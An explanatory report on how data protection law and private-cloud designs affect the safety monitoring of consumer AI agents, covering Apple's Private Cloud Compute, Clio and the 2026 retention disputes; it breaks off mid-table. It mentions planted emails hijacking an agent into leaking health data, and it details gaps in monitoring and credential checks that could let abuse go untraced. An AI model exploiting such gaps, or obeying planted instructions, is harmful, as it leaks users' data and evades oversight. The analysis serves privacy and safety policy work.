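Purpose limitation stops a company from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that open-ended agents fundamentally challenge this principle because they devise their own ways of reaching a goal. Monitoring is easier to reconcile with the principle because the provider can decide what the monitoring is for before the first session begins.

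One stored copy of a chat can serve several purposes. Providers store chats mainly so that consumers can return to them. Searching those chats for misuse requires no extra storage, but it is a different purpose and needs its own legal basis. When Marta deletes the chat, the first purpose ends, and the provider can keep the copy only if safety alone justifies it. Using flagged sessions to train a better fraud detector would be another purpose, and the DPC's objection to training on private messages has no stated exception for safety models.

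A provider must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Monitoring millions of mailboxes and health portals surely qualifies. If the assessment finds a high risk that the provider can't reduce, the provider must consult the regulator before starting. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) caution that carrying out a risk assessment doesn't by itself make processing lawful. Sometimes the right conclusion is to redesign the system or not to start. Companies don't have to publish these assessments, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a provider considered a shorter window.

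### Access, deletion and closed accounts

Marta can ask for a copy of her personal data, including her chats. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's written comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. By the same logic, Marta can also see a safety score or a reviewer's note on her session, unless an exception applies, for instance to protect another person or a criminal investigation.

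Marta's sister has the same legal right, but to use it she would first have to suspect that Marta used an agent, and the provider would then have to search Marta's sessions for the sister's name. If the provider can't identify her in its records, the GDPR doesn't oblige it to collect more data just to answer her.

Both sisters can also object to monitoring that relies on legitimate interests. The provider must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override the sisters' interests. It would have such reasons for a session that shows fraud, but it is less clear what they would be for Marta's errand after a check had cleared it. A provider would answer that comparing sessions only works if it covers accounts that don't look suspicious yet, and that fraudsters would be the first to object. That is a good reason to keep a few days of sessions despite an objection, but a much weaker reason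 to keep them for months.

Article 22 may apply when software closes an account without human involvement. It restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a chatbot probably wouldn't count for most people, but losing an agent that manages their appointments, bills and email might. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, but it must let the user put their case to a human and contest the result. If the decision relies on health data, the only exceptions are explicit consent and substantial public interest, so a provider that automatically banned Marta because of what its software detected on the clinic's portal would have a weak legal case.

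Having an employee hurriedly approve an automated decision doesn't exempt it from the GDPR's restrictions. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The same year, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. A provider's risk score could fall under that ruling if reviewers nearly always followed it.

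### The argument that the GDPR itself requires logs

Providers can fairly complain that the GDPR places conflicting demands on them. Article 32 requires security that suits the risk, and Article 5(2) requires proof of compliance. Suppose a planted email tricks Marta's agent into sending her test results to a stranger. That may well be a personal data breach, which the provider must normally report to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the risk to Marta is high, the provider must tell her too. Without a record of the session, the provider might never notice the leak and couldn't tell her where her results went.

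The Court increased this burden in 2023 when it ruled that a controller has to prove its security was adequate. The case arose after hackers stole millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency. The DPC also holds companies responsible for ongoing monitoring of AI systems after launch, according to Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026). A company that immediately deleted everything could be unable to answer a regulator's questions, a customer's complaint or a court claim.

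This is a good argument for keeping some records, but it shows less about what they should contain. To investigate the leak, the provider needs to know that the agent sent an attachment from a certain email to a certain address at 15:04 on Thursday, and whether Marta approved it. It doesn't usually need the attachment, which is still in her mailbox. A log of actions would satisfy most of what Articles 5(2) and 32 require, and it would do much less damage if someone stole it than stored content would, which the provider also has to secure.

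However, an action log doesn't include the text the agent saw. If the agent booked the wrong clinic because it misread a letter, only that text would explain the mistake, and a web page may have changed by the time anyone looks. Keeping the text for a few days, or letting Marta choose to keep it, would be enough for most such disputes. The security articles make it hard to argue for storing nothing, but they don't justify storing for a month every email a company's agents read.

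### What regulators have said about agents

Regulators have so far published more warnings than rules. In January 2026, the UK's ICO published a long report on agents, which it said was not guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes. In his statement of 24 November, Malcolm wrote that the ICO expects companies to build privacy into consumer agents from the outset and will act against those that rush to market without considering the risks. The ICO had just closed a call for evidence for its spring 2027 guidance. He did not say how long a provider may keep sessions for safety, which would be useful for the guidance to cover.

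The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide forum of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on agents in November 2026. *AI and Education*, from France's regulator, the CNIL, mentions it among the meeting's results. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner helped to draft the resolution, which isn't binding. It urges organisations to consider privacy risks when they design or use agents and encourages developers to look for new solutions, according to HK01's *私隱公署打擊「起底」奪全球執法大獎 牽頭草擬代理式AI私隱決議* (2026). The G7's privacy authorities discussed agents in June and agreed to share information, but Mondaq's *G7 Data Protection And Privacy Authorities Discuss Key Data Protection Issues* reports that they issued no joint statement on agents.

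The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is further along with its guidelines. Its May 2026 draft applies Convention 108, an international data protection treaty, to language models and agents. The draft describes finding out who is accountable in a chain of AI companies as a persistent difficulty. The guidelines will guide the treaty's members without creating new duties.

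Ireland's DPC has had the most direct contact with providers. It reviewed about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. It had dealt with five companies' plans to launch agents in the EU, but told ITPro little about them except that it was still unclear how the agents use personal data. The DPC doesn't approve products, so a launch in Europe doesn't show that it has accepted a provider's retention period. In its December statement, it promised to keep examining other data protection issues with agents, and safety monitoring should be one of them.

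### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The Council and Parliament then have to negotiate, and the current GDPR applies in full until they finish.

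The most relevant proposal, a new Article 88 bis, would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. The privacy group noyb believes it would presume that an AI company's interest outweighs everyone else's, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI* reports that, under the Council's text, developing or running an AI system is expressly not a legitimate interest in itself, so a company would still have to name a specific interest and show that the processing is necessary. If that wording survives, the article would change little for safety monitoring, which can already rely on legitimate interests. However, the Council dropped the European Commission's proposed unconditional right to object, which would have let Marta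 refuse without an argument about compelling reasons.

Two other changes could matter more. The Council would allow some processing of sensitive data in AI development and operation, with safeguards. According to KIberblick, the exception covers sensitive data that ends up in training material incidentally, and companies would have to delete any they find. It is unclear whether the exception would also cover a clinic letter in a safety log, and it would help if Parliament clarified this.

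The Council would also add an Article 25a on pseudonymised data, which is data with the direct identifiers removed. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the article follows a 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice. The same data could be personal for the company that holds the key but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable way of identifying anyone. Removing the account name before sending chats to outside reviewers wouldn't exempt a provider from the GDPR. Reviewers who work on the provider's behalf would still be covered, and the clinic's letter would still identify Marta.

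## Agents on the device and in private clouds the operator cannot read

The provider could avoid ever holding the clinic's letter in readable form, instead of taking Marta's name off a stored chat. Marta could run the model on her own device, hide sensitive details before they leave it, or use a private cloud, a remote AI service whose operator cannot read users' requests. All of these reduce the risk from leaks, lawsuits and curious staff, but they make it harder for the provider to notice when an agent goes wrong.

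### Local models and local agent software

An agent consists of a model and the harness around it, and people often call an agent "local" when only one of the two runs on the user's device. A local model runs on the user's phone or laptop, so it can read an email without the text leaving the device. Local agent software is only the harness. It opens the mailbox, runs the tools and keeps the history on the user's machine, but it may send every step to a model in a data centre.

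OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people install on their own computers and direct through messaging apps, usually combines local software with a cloud model. It keeps its memory in files that the owner can open, edit or delete. But if the owner connects it to Claude or GPT, the emails it reads go to Anthropic or OpenAI, which may log them under their developer terms. If the owner connects it to a local model instead, no AI company receives anything.

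| Setup | What the model's operator receives | What stays with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Local software, local model | Nothing | Everything except what the agent sends to websites and other people |
| Local software, cloud model | Every input to the model, including emails and web pages | The history, files and sign-in cookies |
| Local filter, cloud model | The same inputs with some details hidden | The hidden details and the history |
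| Local software, private cloud | Content it cannot read, plus facts such as the size of the request | The history |

Even a fully local agent reveals some of its activity to the services it uses. The clinic sees a visit to its portal, and Daniel's email company receives the message about the budget meeting.

### What a phone can do by itself

Apple's Siri AI, launched in September 2026, divides its work between the phone and the cloud. It searches the user's messages, emails and photos with an index on the phone, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually*. It can also do small jobs such as creating a reminder from what is on the screen. A recent iPhone could therefore probably find Marta's clinic letter without sending it anywhere. When a request is too complex for the phone's model, Siri sends it to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's private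 cloud.

*Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) describes five new Apple models in three privacy tiers. Apple reserves its most capable cloud model, which runs in Google's data centres, for the most demanding work, including "agentic tool-use and complex reasoning". Apple therefore sends the work most like Marta's errand, which involves many steps and several tools, furthest from the phone.

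Long tasks are hard for small models because errors add up. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake would complete a 20-step errand 36% of the time. If it got 99% of steps right, it would complete the errand 82% of the time. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but they show why a model that summarises a letter well may be a poor choice for rearranging an appointment.

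The division of tasks between device and cloud also changes. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) tested which features used the cloud on an earlier version of Apple's Mac software. Proofreading and rewriting ran on the device, while summarising an email on request and suggesting a reply went to PCC. Image generation also ran on the device, but by September 2026 Apple was giving it as an example of a cloud task. The paper found that the operating system chose between the two without telling the user and had no setting to allow only local models.

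Siri AI can still do much less than OpenAI's dots. On 3 November Apple gave developers an early preview of tools for adding more actions, and they will be able to submit the resulting apps in spring, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026). ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reports that at launch Siri AI was also unavailable in China and, on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches, in the EU, though it was available in the UK. Experience with PCC therefore comes mostly from an assistant that summarises and searches, which has fewer ways to do harm than an agent that can browse the web and make payments.

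### Hiding details before they leave the device

A model on the user's device that isn't good enough to do a task may still be able to hide private information from the agent that does it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *PrivWeb*, an add-on that uses a small language model on the user's computer to find private information on a web page and disguise it before the agent reads the page. It hides less sensitive details by default and lists them in a side panel where the user can change the setting. When it finds something highly sensitive, it pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or deny access.

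PrivWeb's average detection accuracy was 75.4%. It scored 100% on some categories, including addresses and health information, so it would probably catch the diagnoses on Marta's portal, but it must have done much worse on others. In a study of 14 people doing tasks such as shopping and booking travel, participants felt their privacy was at less risk than with versions that lacked the controls, and they reported no extra mental effort. These ratings don't measure how much private information got through.

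An agent also needs some of the details that a filter hides. The clinic's portal may require Marta's date of birth. Software on her laptop could show the cloud model a placeholder and type in the real date itself. This works when the model only has to copy the hidden text, but not when it has to interpret the text, for example to work out which of two letters concerns Thursday's appointment. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier design, AgentSymbiotic, that hands sensitive steps to a small local model. That model could read both of Marta's letters and send the cloud model only the clinic's web address and the appointment time.

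Filtering gives the provider roughly the action log that would satisfy most of the GDPR's security duties. The provider's monitor could detect that the agent had emailed an attachment to an unfamiliar address, but not whether the attachment was a test result or a recipe. When the concern is a hijacked agent, this might be enough to justify pausing the task and asking Marta.

### Private Cloud Compute, step by step

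A large model can't answer a question about a letter while the letter is encrypted. This rules out the end-to-end encryption that messaging apps use, in which the company only passes on text it can't read. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical overview from 2024, describes an alternative in which the user's device encrypts the request so that only particular servers can open it. Apple has built those servers to keep its own staff out.

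Suppose Siri needs a cloud model to make sense of Marta's clinic letter.

1. Credentials: at some earlier point, Marta's phone has proved to an Apple identity service that it is an eligible device. It received a long-lived credential, which it exchanged for a batch of single-use ones. Apple signs these "blind", rather like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. It can later recognise its own signature but can't tell which phone it signed for.
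2. Choice of servers: the phone receives a short list of servers that are ready to help. It checks each server's attestation, the signed fingerprint of the software it is running, against a public log. It refuses to use a server whose software isn't in the log.
3. Encryption: the phone encrypts the letter and Marta's question with keys that only the chosen servers can use. The machines that pass the request along can't open it.
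4. Relay: the request travels through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees Marta's internet address but can't read the request. Apple's side receives the request without the address.
5. Admission: a gateway checks the single-use credential, again without reading the letter.
6. Processing: one of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model and sends back the answer.
7. Deletion: the server deletes the request and the answer. It also discards the encryption keys for its storage whenever it restarts, so nobody could read data that an error had left there.

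The arrangement depends on the public log, which lets outsiders know what the servers are running. Apple can add entries but can't remove one without detection. It promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers can run that software in a simulated server on a Mac. The company offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious attacks. A bad release would appear in the log at once, but researchers might have to wait three months to find out what it did.

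Deleting everything after each answer works well for an agent's loop, because the harness on Marta's phone can keep the history and resend it at each step. It works much less well for a dot, which keeps running in the cloud while her phone is off. Apple's original design couldn't host an agent like that without some way to store encrypted files and cookies between steps.

### What the five requirements take away from oversight

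Apple's five requirements for PCC all protect Marta from Apple and from anyone who breaks into its systems, but each also removes something a provider might use to catch a fraudster or a hijacked agent.

| Requirement | What it means | What oversight loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards | Any stored history for comparing sessions or finding out what went wrong |
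| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits, not just company policy, protect the data | The option to make an exception for one urgent case |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no way to look inside a running server, even during an outage | Inspection of a live session by an employee |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't pick out one person's requests without attacking the whole system | Linking requests to an account, and so warnings, bans and referrals to police |
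| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can check that the servers run the published software | Secret checks, since criminals can study published ones |

Non-targetability probably weakens oversight the most. With ordinary zero data retention, a provider deletes the text but still knows whose request it is, so it can close the account when a live check finds something alarming. On PCC, a check could find the same thing in Marta's request and Apple still wouldn't know she had sent it. Her name may well be in the letter, but the server has no channel for reporting it to Apple.

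The five requests that together revealed a plan to defraud an elderly relative would pass through PCC as unrelated, anonymous requests. In the simulation by Brown and colleagues, judging each conversation alone instead of comparing accounts reduced detections by about a sixth. If OpenAI had used a system like PCC, it could not have banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account or considered calling the police.

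The same features would have protected OpenAI's users from the preservation order in the New York Times case. Apple has no retention setting it could have changed to comply. To keep requests, it would have to write new software and put it in the public log, where researchers could find the change. A court or government might still demand this, but couldn't easily do so in secret.

### What oversight is left

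A private cloud still leaves several ways to control an agent. One is for the model to refuse a request, which requires no record and no human reader. If someone asks for a fake bank email to send to pensioners, a well-trained model will decline on Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) as it would anywhere else.

An operator can also run automated checks inside the enclave. Meta does this in Private Processing, its private cloud for WhatsApp, where a separate enclave checks whether the model's summaries meet the company's standards. OpenAI's planned Private Safety Processing also relies on automated checks. A false alarm does less harm here than on an ordinary service, because the worst outcome for an innocent user is a refused request. But someone with bad intentions can rephrase a refused request and try again, and the check has no record of earlier refusals.

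Apple limits how many requests a device can make by controlling how many single-use credentials it receives, and it can block a long-lived credential that someone uses excessively. Dittmar and colleagues hit a limit of roughly 1,000 requests a day, and even 400 in a row could lead to a block lasting a month or two. These limits might slow down someone who is testing hundreds of versions of a forbidden prompt, but they would not affect a fraudster who sends only five.

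Each encrypted request includes the phone's long-lived credential. Apple says in its documentation that it might use this credential to act against abuse in future, but hasn't yet done so. A server could, for example, count serious alerts against a credential and stop accepting it after the third, without anyone learning whose phone it was. This would restore some cross-session monitoring with a modest loss of privacy. Apple would have to relax its rule against keeping any data, but only to store the number of alerts for each credential.

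Apart from this, Apple says little in its public accounts of PCC about users who misuse the model or about agents that exceed their instructions. It mostly describes threats to users' data. Its bounty categories cover accidental disclosure, attacks that arrive through user requests, and attacks by people with physical or internal access. This focus was reasonable for a service that summarised emails, but it is less reasonable now that Apple runs agent tasks on the same system.

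Apple can also change the service for everybody. If it learned that a planted email was hijacking Siri, it could retrain the model, add a filter or switch off a feature. But it might learn of the attack late. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a security company's review of the design, points out that the restricted logs could prevent Apple's engineers from noticing when a model gets worse because people are using it in new ways. Apple does collect the approximate size of a request, the feature involved and the time it took, and users can choose to share aggregate statistics, but none of this would show that an agent had written to the wrong person.

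Finally, Marta can switch on an "Apple Intelligence & PCC Report" in her phone's privacy settings and export a list of the requests her phone sent to PCC. The list also covers requests to Apple Intelligence Extensions if she enables them. According to Apple, on a Mac she can choose a report for the last 15 minutes or the last seven days. The export is a technical file that most people would find tedious. Before the 2026 upgrade, heise online's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* found that the export stayed empty for many users, for unclear reasons.

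Marta can use the report to check when her data left the phone, which is different from checking what the agent did. If Siri sent the wrong message on Monday and Daniel mentioned it on Wednesday of the next week, a seven-day report would no longer cover it. Siri's new app keeps past conversations and syncs them through iCloud, so she might find the answer there. But this means that even if her conversations are private from the cloud model, there is still a record of them, and anyone who can unlock her phone may be able to read it.

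### Apple's extension into Google's data centres

PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's buildings. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of it would run on Google Cloud, using Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple had based its new models on the technology behind Google's Gemini. The extension is the part of PCC that matters most for agents, because Apple sends agentic tool use there.

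Google owns the buildings and the machines, but Apple says it keeps complete control of PCC's software and that its devices will trust only software it has approved. Apple kept the same five requirements. It also keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the service, and for the most sensitive components it requires evidence from two independent hardware vendors before it trusts the software. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Google's contribution, which includes open-source host software that outsiders can inspect.

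The promised protections weren't all in place at the start. Apple wrote that the service on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, but didn't list which were missing. Its privacy page of 14 September, the month Siri AI launched, describes PCC as a single service and doesn't say how far the work on Google's machines had progressed. In November, Observer still reported the general promise that Apple neither retains the data nor can access it. Users of the most agent-like features therefore have the least information about which protections apply to them. Apple could fix this by publishing a short, dated list of the protections in place.

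Outside assurance also lags behind the expansion. Apple (2026) has published a SOC 3 report, a standard form of assurance report, on the system that prepares PCC's machines for use. It covers May 2025 to April 2026, before the expansion was announced. Apple has promised researchers access to live servers on Google Cloud, and an updated security guide by the end of the year.

*Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that in July Apple added a pop-up for features that send data to Google Cloud. The pop-up asks for the user's consent, according to *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (MacDailyNews, 2026). This partly answers the complaint that Apple didn't tell people when their requests left the phone, though Marta's sister won't see the pop-up.

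Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) summarises four levels for judging cloud AI that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, proposed at a conference later in June. At level 0, users rely mainly on the company's policies. Level 1 adds sealed systems that outsiders can audit, level 2 adds anonymity and public verification, and level 3 adds defences against hardware tampering and against attacks that infer secrets from a machine's behaviour. The scale is useful even though Apple designed it around its own strengths. By its definitions, an ordinary consumer chat service that stores readable histories is at level 0, even if it has a good privacy policy.

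### Google's and Meta's private clouds

Google and Meta run private clouds of their own. The table compares them with Apple's.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2024 | November 2025 | 2025 |
| Main use | Apple Intelligence and Siri | AI features on Pixel phones | Message summaries and writing help in WhatsApp |
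| Hardware | Apple chips; since June 2026 also Intel and Nvidia chips at Google | Google's AI chips and AMD processors | AMD processors and Nvidia graphics processors |
| Hiding the user's internet address | Third-party relay | Relay | Third-party relay |
| What outsiders can examine | All production software in compiled form, some source code, a test environment | A summary of an outside audit | Detailed outside audits and some software |
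| Main obstacle to checking it | Nobody outside Apple can rebuild the software from source | Google publishes neither the compiled software nor the source code | Outsiders can only partly rebuild the software |

*OpenPcc* (2026), a research paper that proposes an open alternative, compares several designs for private AI services. It credits Apple and Google with encryption, deletion, anonymity and attestation, but Apple does better on openness because researchers can at least download the software its servers run. For Google, they must rely on the company's description and its auditors. Anthropic has published a general design for private AI processing but, according to the paper, no software that others could inspect.

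None of this covers the companies' main agents. Gemini can use its remote browser only if activity is saved, so the browser's terms are very different from those of Private AI Compute. Observer reports that researchers found that links people shared from Meta's Muse agent could expose sensitive information, and that Meta suspended the feature. An enclave wouldn't have prevented this, because it protects data from the operator but doesn't stop a product from publishing too much.

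Meta deserves credit for letting Trail of Bits publish an unflattering audit of Private Processing. The audit found that a malicious server could have identified individual users by giving them distinctive encryption keys. An attacker who had once extracted a key from a machine could also have kept using it, because the system didn't check that attestations were recent. Meta fixed the attestation problem. The auditors also rated the lack of reproducible software as a serious weakness, since changing a single instruction could be enough to create a back door. Meta has since made some progress on this.

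### What researchers have found in Apple's system

A reproducible build lets anyone compile a company's published source code and check that the result is identical to the program on its servers. Apple doesn't offer this. Its log proves which program is running, but Apple publishes only part of the source code, so researchers have to take the compiled program apart to learn what it does. This is slow, and they may miss something subtle. The log still makes cheating risky, because Apple would have to leave permanent public evidence.

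Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices, and their results are mostly reassuring. The devices followed the main parts of the published protocol, and answers to new requests showed no sign of depending on earlier requests. This is consistent with a system that has no memory, but a server that secretly stored requests without using them would have passed the same test.

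They also found that Apple's servers didn't do everything its documentation describes. The servers didn't check that a single-use credential belonged with the long-lived one in the same request, or verify the long-lived credential's signature, even though the code to verify it exists. Neither flaw exposed anyone's letters. But the missing signature check matters for oversight, because someone could exploit it to evade measures against abuse that Apple may add later.

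The researchers also found that a number stored with each single-use credential can show which long-lived credential it came from, and so which requests came from the same device. According to them, Apple reduces the risk by giving all the necessary pieces only to the server that handles the request. Nobody can use the link if that server is as sealed as Apple says, but if an attacker got inside one, the requests would be less anonymous than users had been told to expect.

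Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a more practical attack in *Too Private to Tell*. Malicious software on a victim's Mac could steal the credentials if the victim approved a system prompt. The attacker could then use Apple's models from another Mac on the victim's allowance, though the attack didn't reveal the victim's requests. Once the allowance ran out, the victim saw only a message that Apple Intelligence was unavailable. Apple confirmed the flaw, paid the researchers a bounty and changed how Macs store the credentials in macOS 26.2. The researchers told Apple that the fix was incomplete, and Apple was working on further patches when they published in April.

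This attack is relevant to oversight because Apple couldn't trace the thief. On an ordinary service, the provider could compare internet addresses and devices, notice that an account was in use from somewhere else, and warn its owner. Apple designed its system not to have that information. Zhou and colleagues argue that Apple could tie each credential to the device that received it, making a stolen one useless, while still keeping users anonymous. If they are right, better engineering could prevent this kind of theft without anyone monitoring users.

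The two teams disagree about whether single-use credentials can be reused. Dittmar and colleagues could reuse one between two and five times before it failed, whereas Zhou and colleagues concluded that the gateway rejects a credential after its first use. Records of used credentials may take a while to reach all of Apple's servers, or the teams may have tested different versions.

Users of PCC may also have received worse answers in exchange for privacy. When Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's cloud model between December 2025 and March 2026, it scored well below the leading models on a standard test of general knowledge. Apple has since introduced its Gemini-based models, so the gap is probably smaller now. A weaker model also makes an agent less safe, because it is more likely to misread the clinic's letter.

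### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. On Apple's own servers, Apple makes the chip, runs the service and issues the certificates. Trail of Bits objected in 2024 that enclaves offer users only limited guarantees when the operator effectively owns the attestation keys, and *OpenPcc* makes the same criticism. The move to Google's data centres may have helped, since Intel, Nvidia and Google now vouch for the hardware there while Apple runs the software. Users have to trust more companies, but several of them might have to fail or cooperate before anyone could read Marta's letter.

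In January 2024 Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors from Apple and other makers that let one program read fragments of a language model's answers to another user of the same machine. Apple had fixed it in its newest chips, but M2 processors were still vulnerable that June. The reviewers thought non-targetability would limit the danger in PCC, because an attacker couldn't arrange to share a machine with a chosen victim.

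In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves and used them to forge attestations, including for Nvidia's confidential computing. Intel and AMD replied, fairly, that their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. This limitation is a problem for a private cloud because the operator it is supposed to keep out is usually the company with physical access to the servers.

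Apple appears to have planned for this. It photographs the components of its own servers at high resolution before sealing them, checks them again on arrival, and has an outside observer monitor the process. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone for Google's machines, so it added the list of approved hardware and the second source of evidence. A technician who forged Intel's signature should therefore still fail the other check. If that check depends on Google's Titan chip, it would protect better against a rogue employee than against Google itself.

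Homomorphic encryption would avoid the need to trust hardware at all. It lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so the operator couldn't read the letter even with full control of the machine. But it is far too slow at present. One system that *OpenPcc* describes produces about 0.2 tokens (short words or parts of words) a second, so a 100-token email to Daniel would take more than eight minutes to write. The paper's own enclave-based prototype added only a single-digit percentage to the model's computing time, using hardware that anyone can buy. A start-up could therefore build a private agent without designing its own chips, but the prototype ran a small model, and the start-up would still need one good enough to do the errand.

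## Automated safety checks that keep content from the provider's staff

A private cloud protects Marta's letter partly by giving its operator nothing to examine. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each developed a compromise for business customers, in which software compares a customer's sessions over time and reports signs of misuse, but the provider's employees don't see the text. Neither system is available to households, but they are the most developed attempts so far to monitor an agent without letting people read its owner's mail.

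### What leaves the protected area

Each design has a protected area, which may be an enclave, a customer's own storage or just a database that staff aren't allowed to open. Software inside it can read everything, so privacy depends mostly on what the software releases.

A check might wrongly flag the session in which Marta's agent moved her clinic appointment as an attempt by her to get into someone else's medical records.

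| What leaves | What the provider learns | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | Several thousand users had agents manage medical appointments this month | Spot trends and repair a faulty check |
| A safety signal | Marta's account triggered an alert for "unauthorised access, medium severity" | Warn her, or limit or close the account |
| Flagged content | The clinic's letter, the portal pages and her sister's message | Discover that the alert was wrong |
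| Everything | The same for every session, flagged or not | Also search old sessions for something nobody was looking for at the time |

The provider can close Marta's account on the basis of a safety signal, but it can't tell from the signal that she did nothing wrong. Most of the difficulties with the 2026 designs come from this limitation.

### Clio and aggregate statistics

Anthropic built an early system of the aggregate kind. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described it in *Clio*. Its purpose was to show what people used Claude for without having employees read their conversations. Marta's errand would have passed through it like this:

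1. A Claude model reads the session and writes a short summary, such as "the user wants to reschedule a medical appointment". Its instructions are to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
3. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description for it. Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations.
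4. Another model checks the descriptions for anything that could identify a person, and Clio arranges the remaining groups into broader topics.
5. An analyst sees "managing healthcare appointments" and the size of the group.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can describe a large body of conversations well, but it is much weaker evidence of whether Clio would detect a rare one.

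Clio also helped with safety by revealing a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also showed that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged some content, such as job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons players. Anthropic removed the spam accounts, so somebody there must have been able to trace a group back to its accounts. The conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers throughout, and much of the protection came from company policy.

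Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of studies begun in 2025 on how people use Claude at work. Other researchers questioned Clio's privacy. *Urania* (2025) presents a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one conversation can affect the published result. Clio doesn't guarantee such a limit. If the limit, called ε, is 1, including Marta's session can make any given result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a very small chance of failure.

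*Cliopatra* (2026) then attacked a copy of the system by adding conversations designed to be grouped with a target's. An attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom recovered the target's medical history from Clio's output in 39% of cases. The target chats were artificial, and a real attacker would also need to see the group descriptions, which Anthropic mostly keeps private.

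Aggregates have a more basic limitation for catching criminals, because a rule that hides small groups to protect Marta also hides a lone fraudster. A hundred unrelated harmful sessions among ten million would mostly be merged into larger groups or discarded. A provider can learn from aggregates that its checks are faulty or that a new kind of spam is spreading, but it needs more specific information to stop a particular account.

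### The dispute over thirty days

Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Firms could keep zero data retention only in workspaces that didn't use these models. If they bought access through Amazon or Google, the stored data stayed with that cloud company. Anthropic expected complaints and had written in a report that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

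Complaints followed, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Many regulated firms accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that adding Anthropic to the companies that held their data meant notifying customers, rewriting contracts and satisfying internal storage rules. The firms objected less to having their data reviewed than to having Anthropic's staff review it, since a bank or law firm already has its own people who are cleared to read its secrets.

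On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it was already testing with a few customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the announcement with Anthropic's rule. The announcement also came a day after OpenAI said it had paused work on its most powerful unreleased models, so the company had reasons to show that it took both safety and privacy seriously.

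Anthropic responded on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it said it designed with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible firms could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic extended the offer to Fable 5.2 in November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* points out that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The public beta of EFS opened on 23 November, days after the share sale.

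By late November, the treatment of a session with a Fable model depended on who the customer was.

| Customer | Who stores the content | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Firm using EFS | The firm, in its own cloud account | 30 days |
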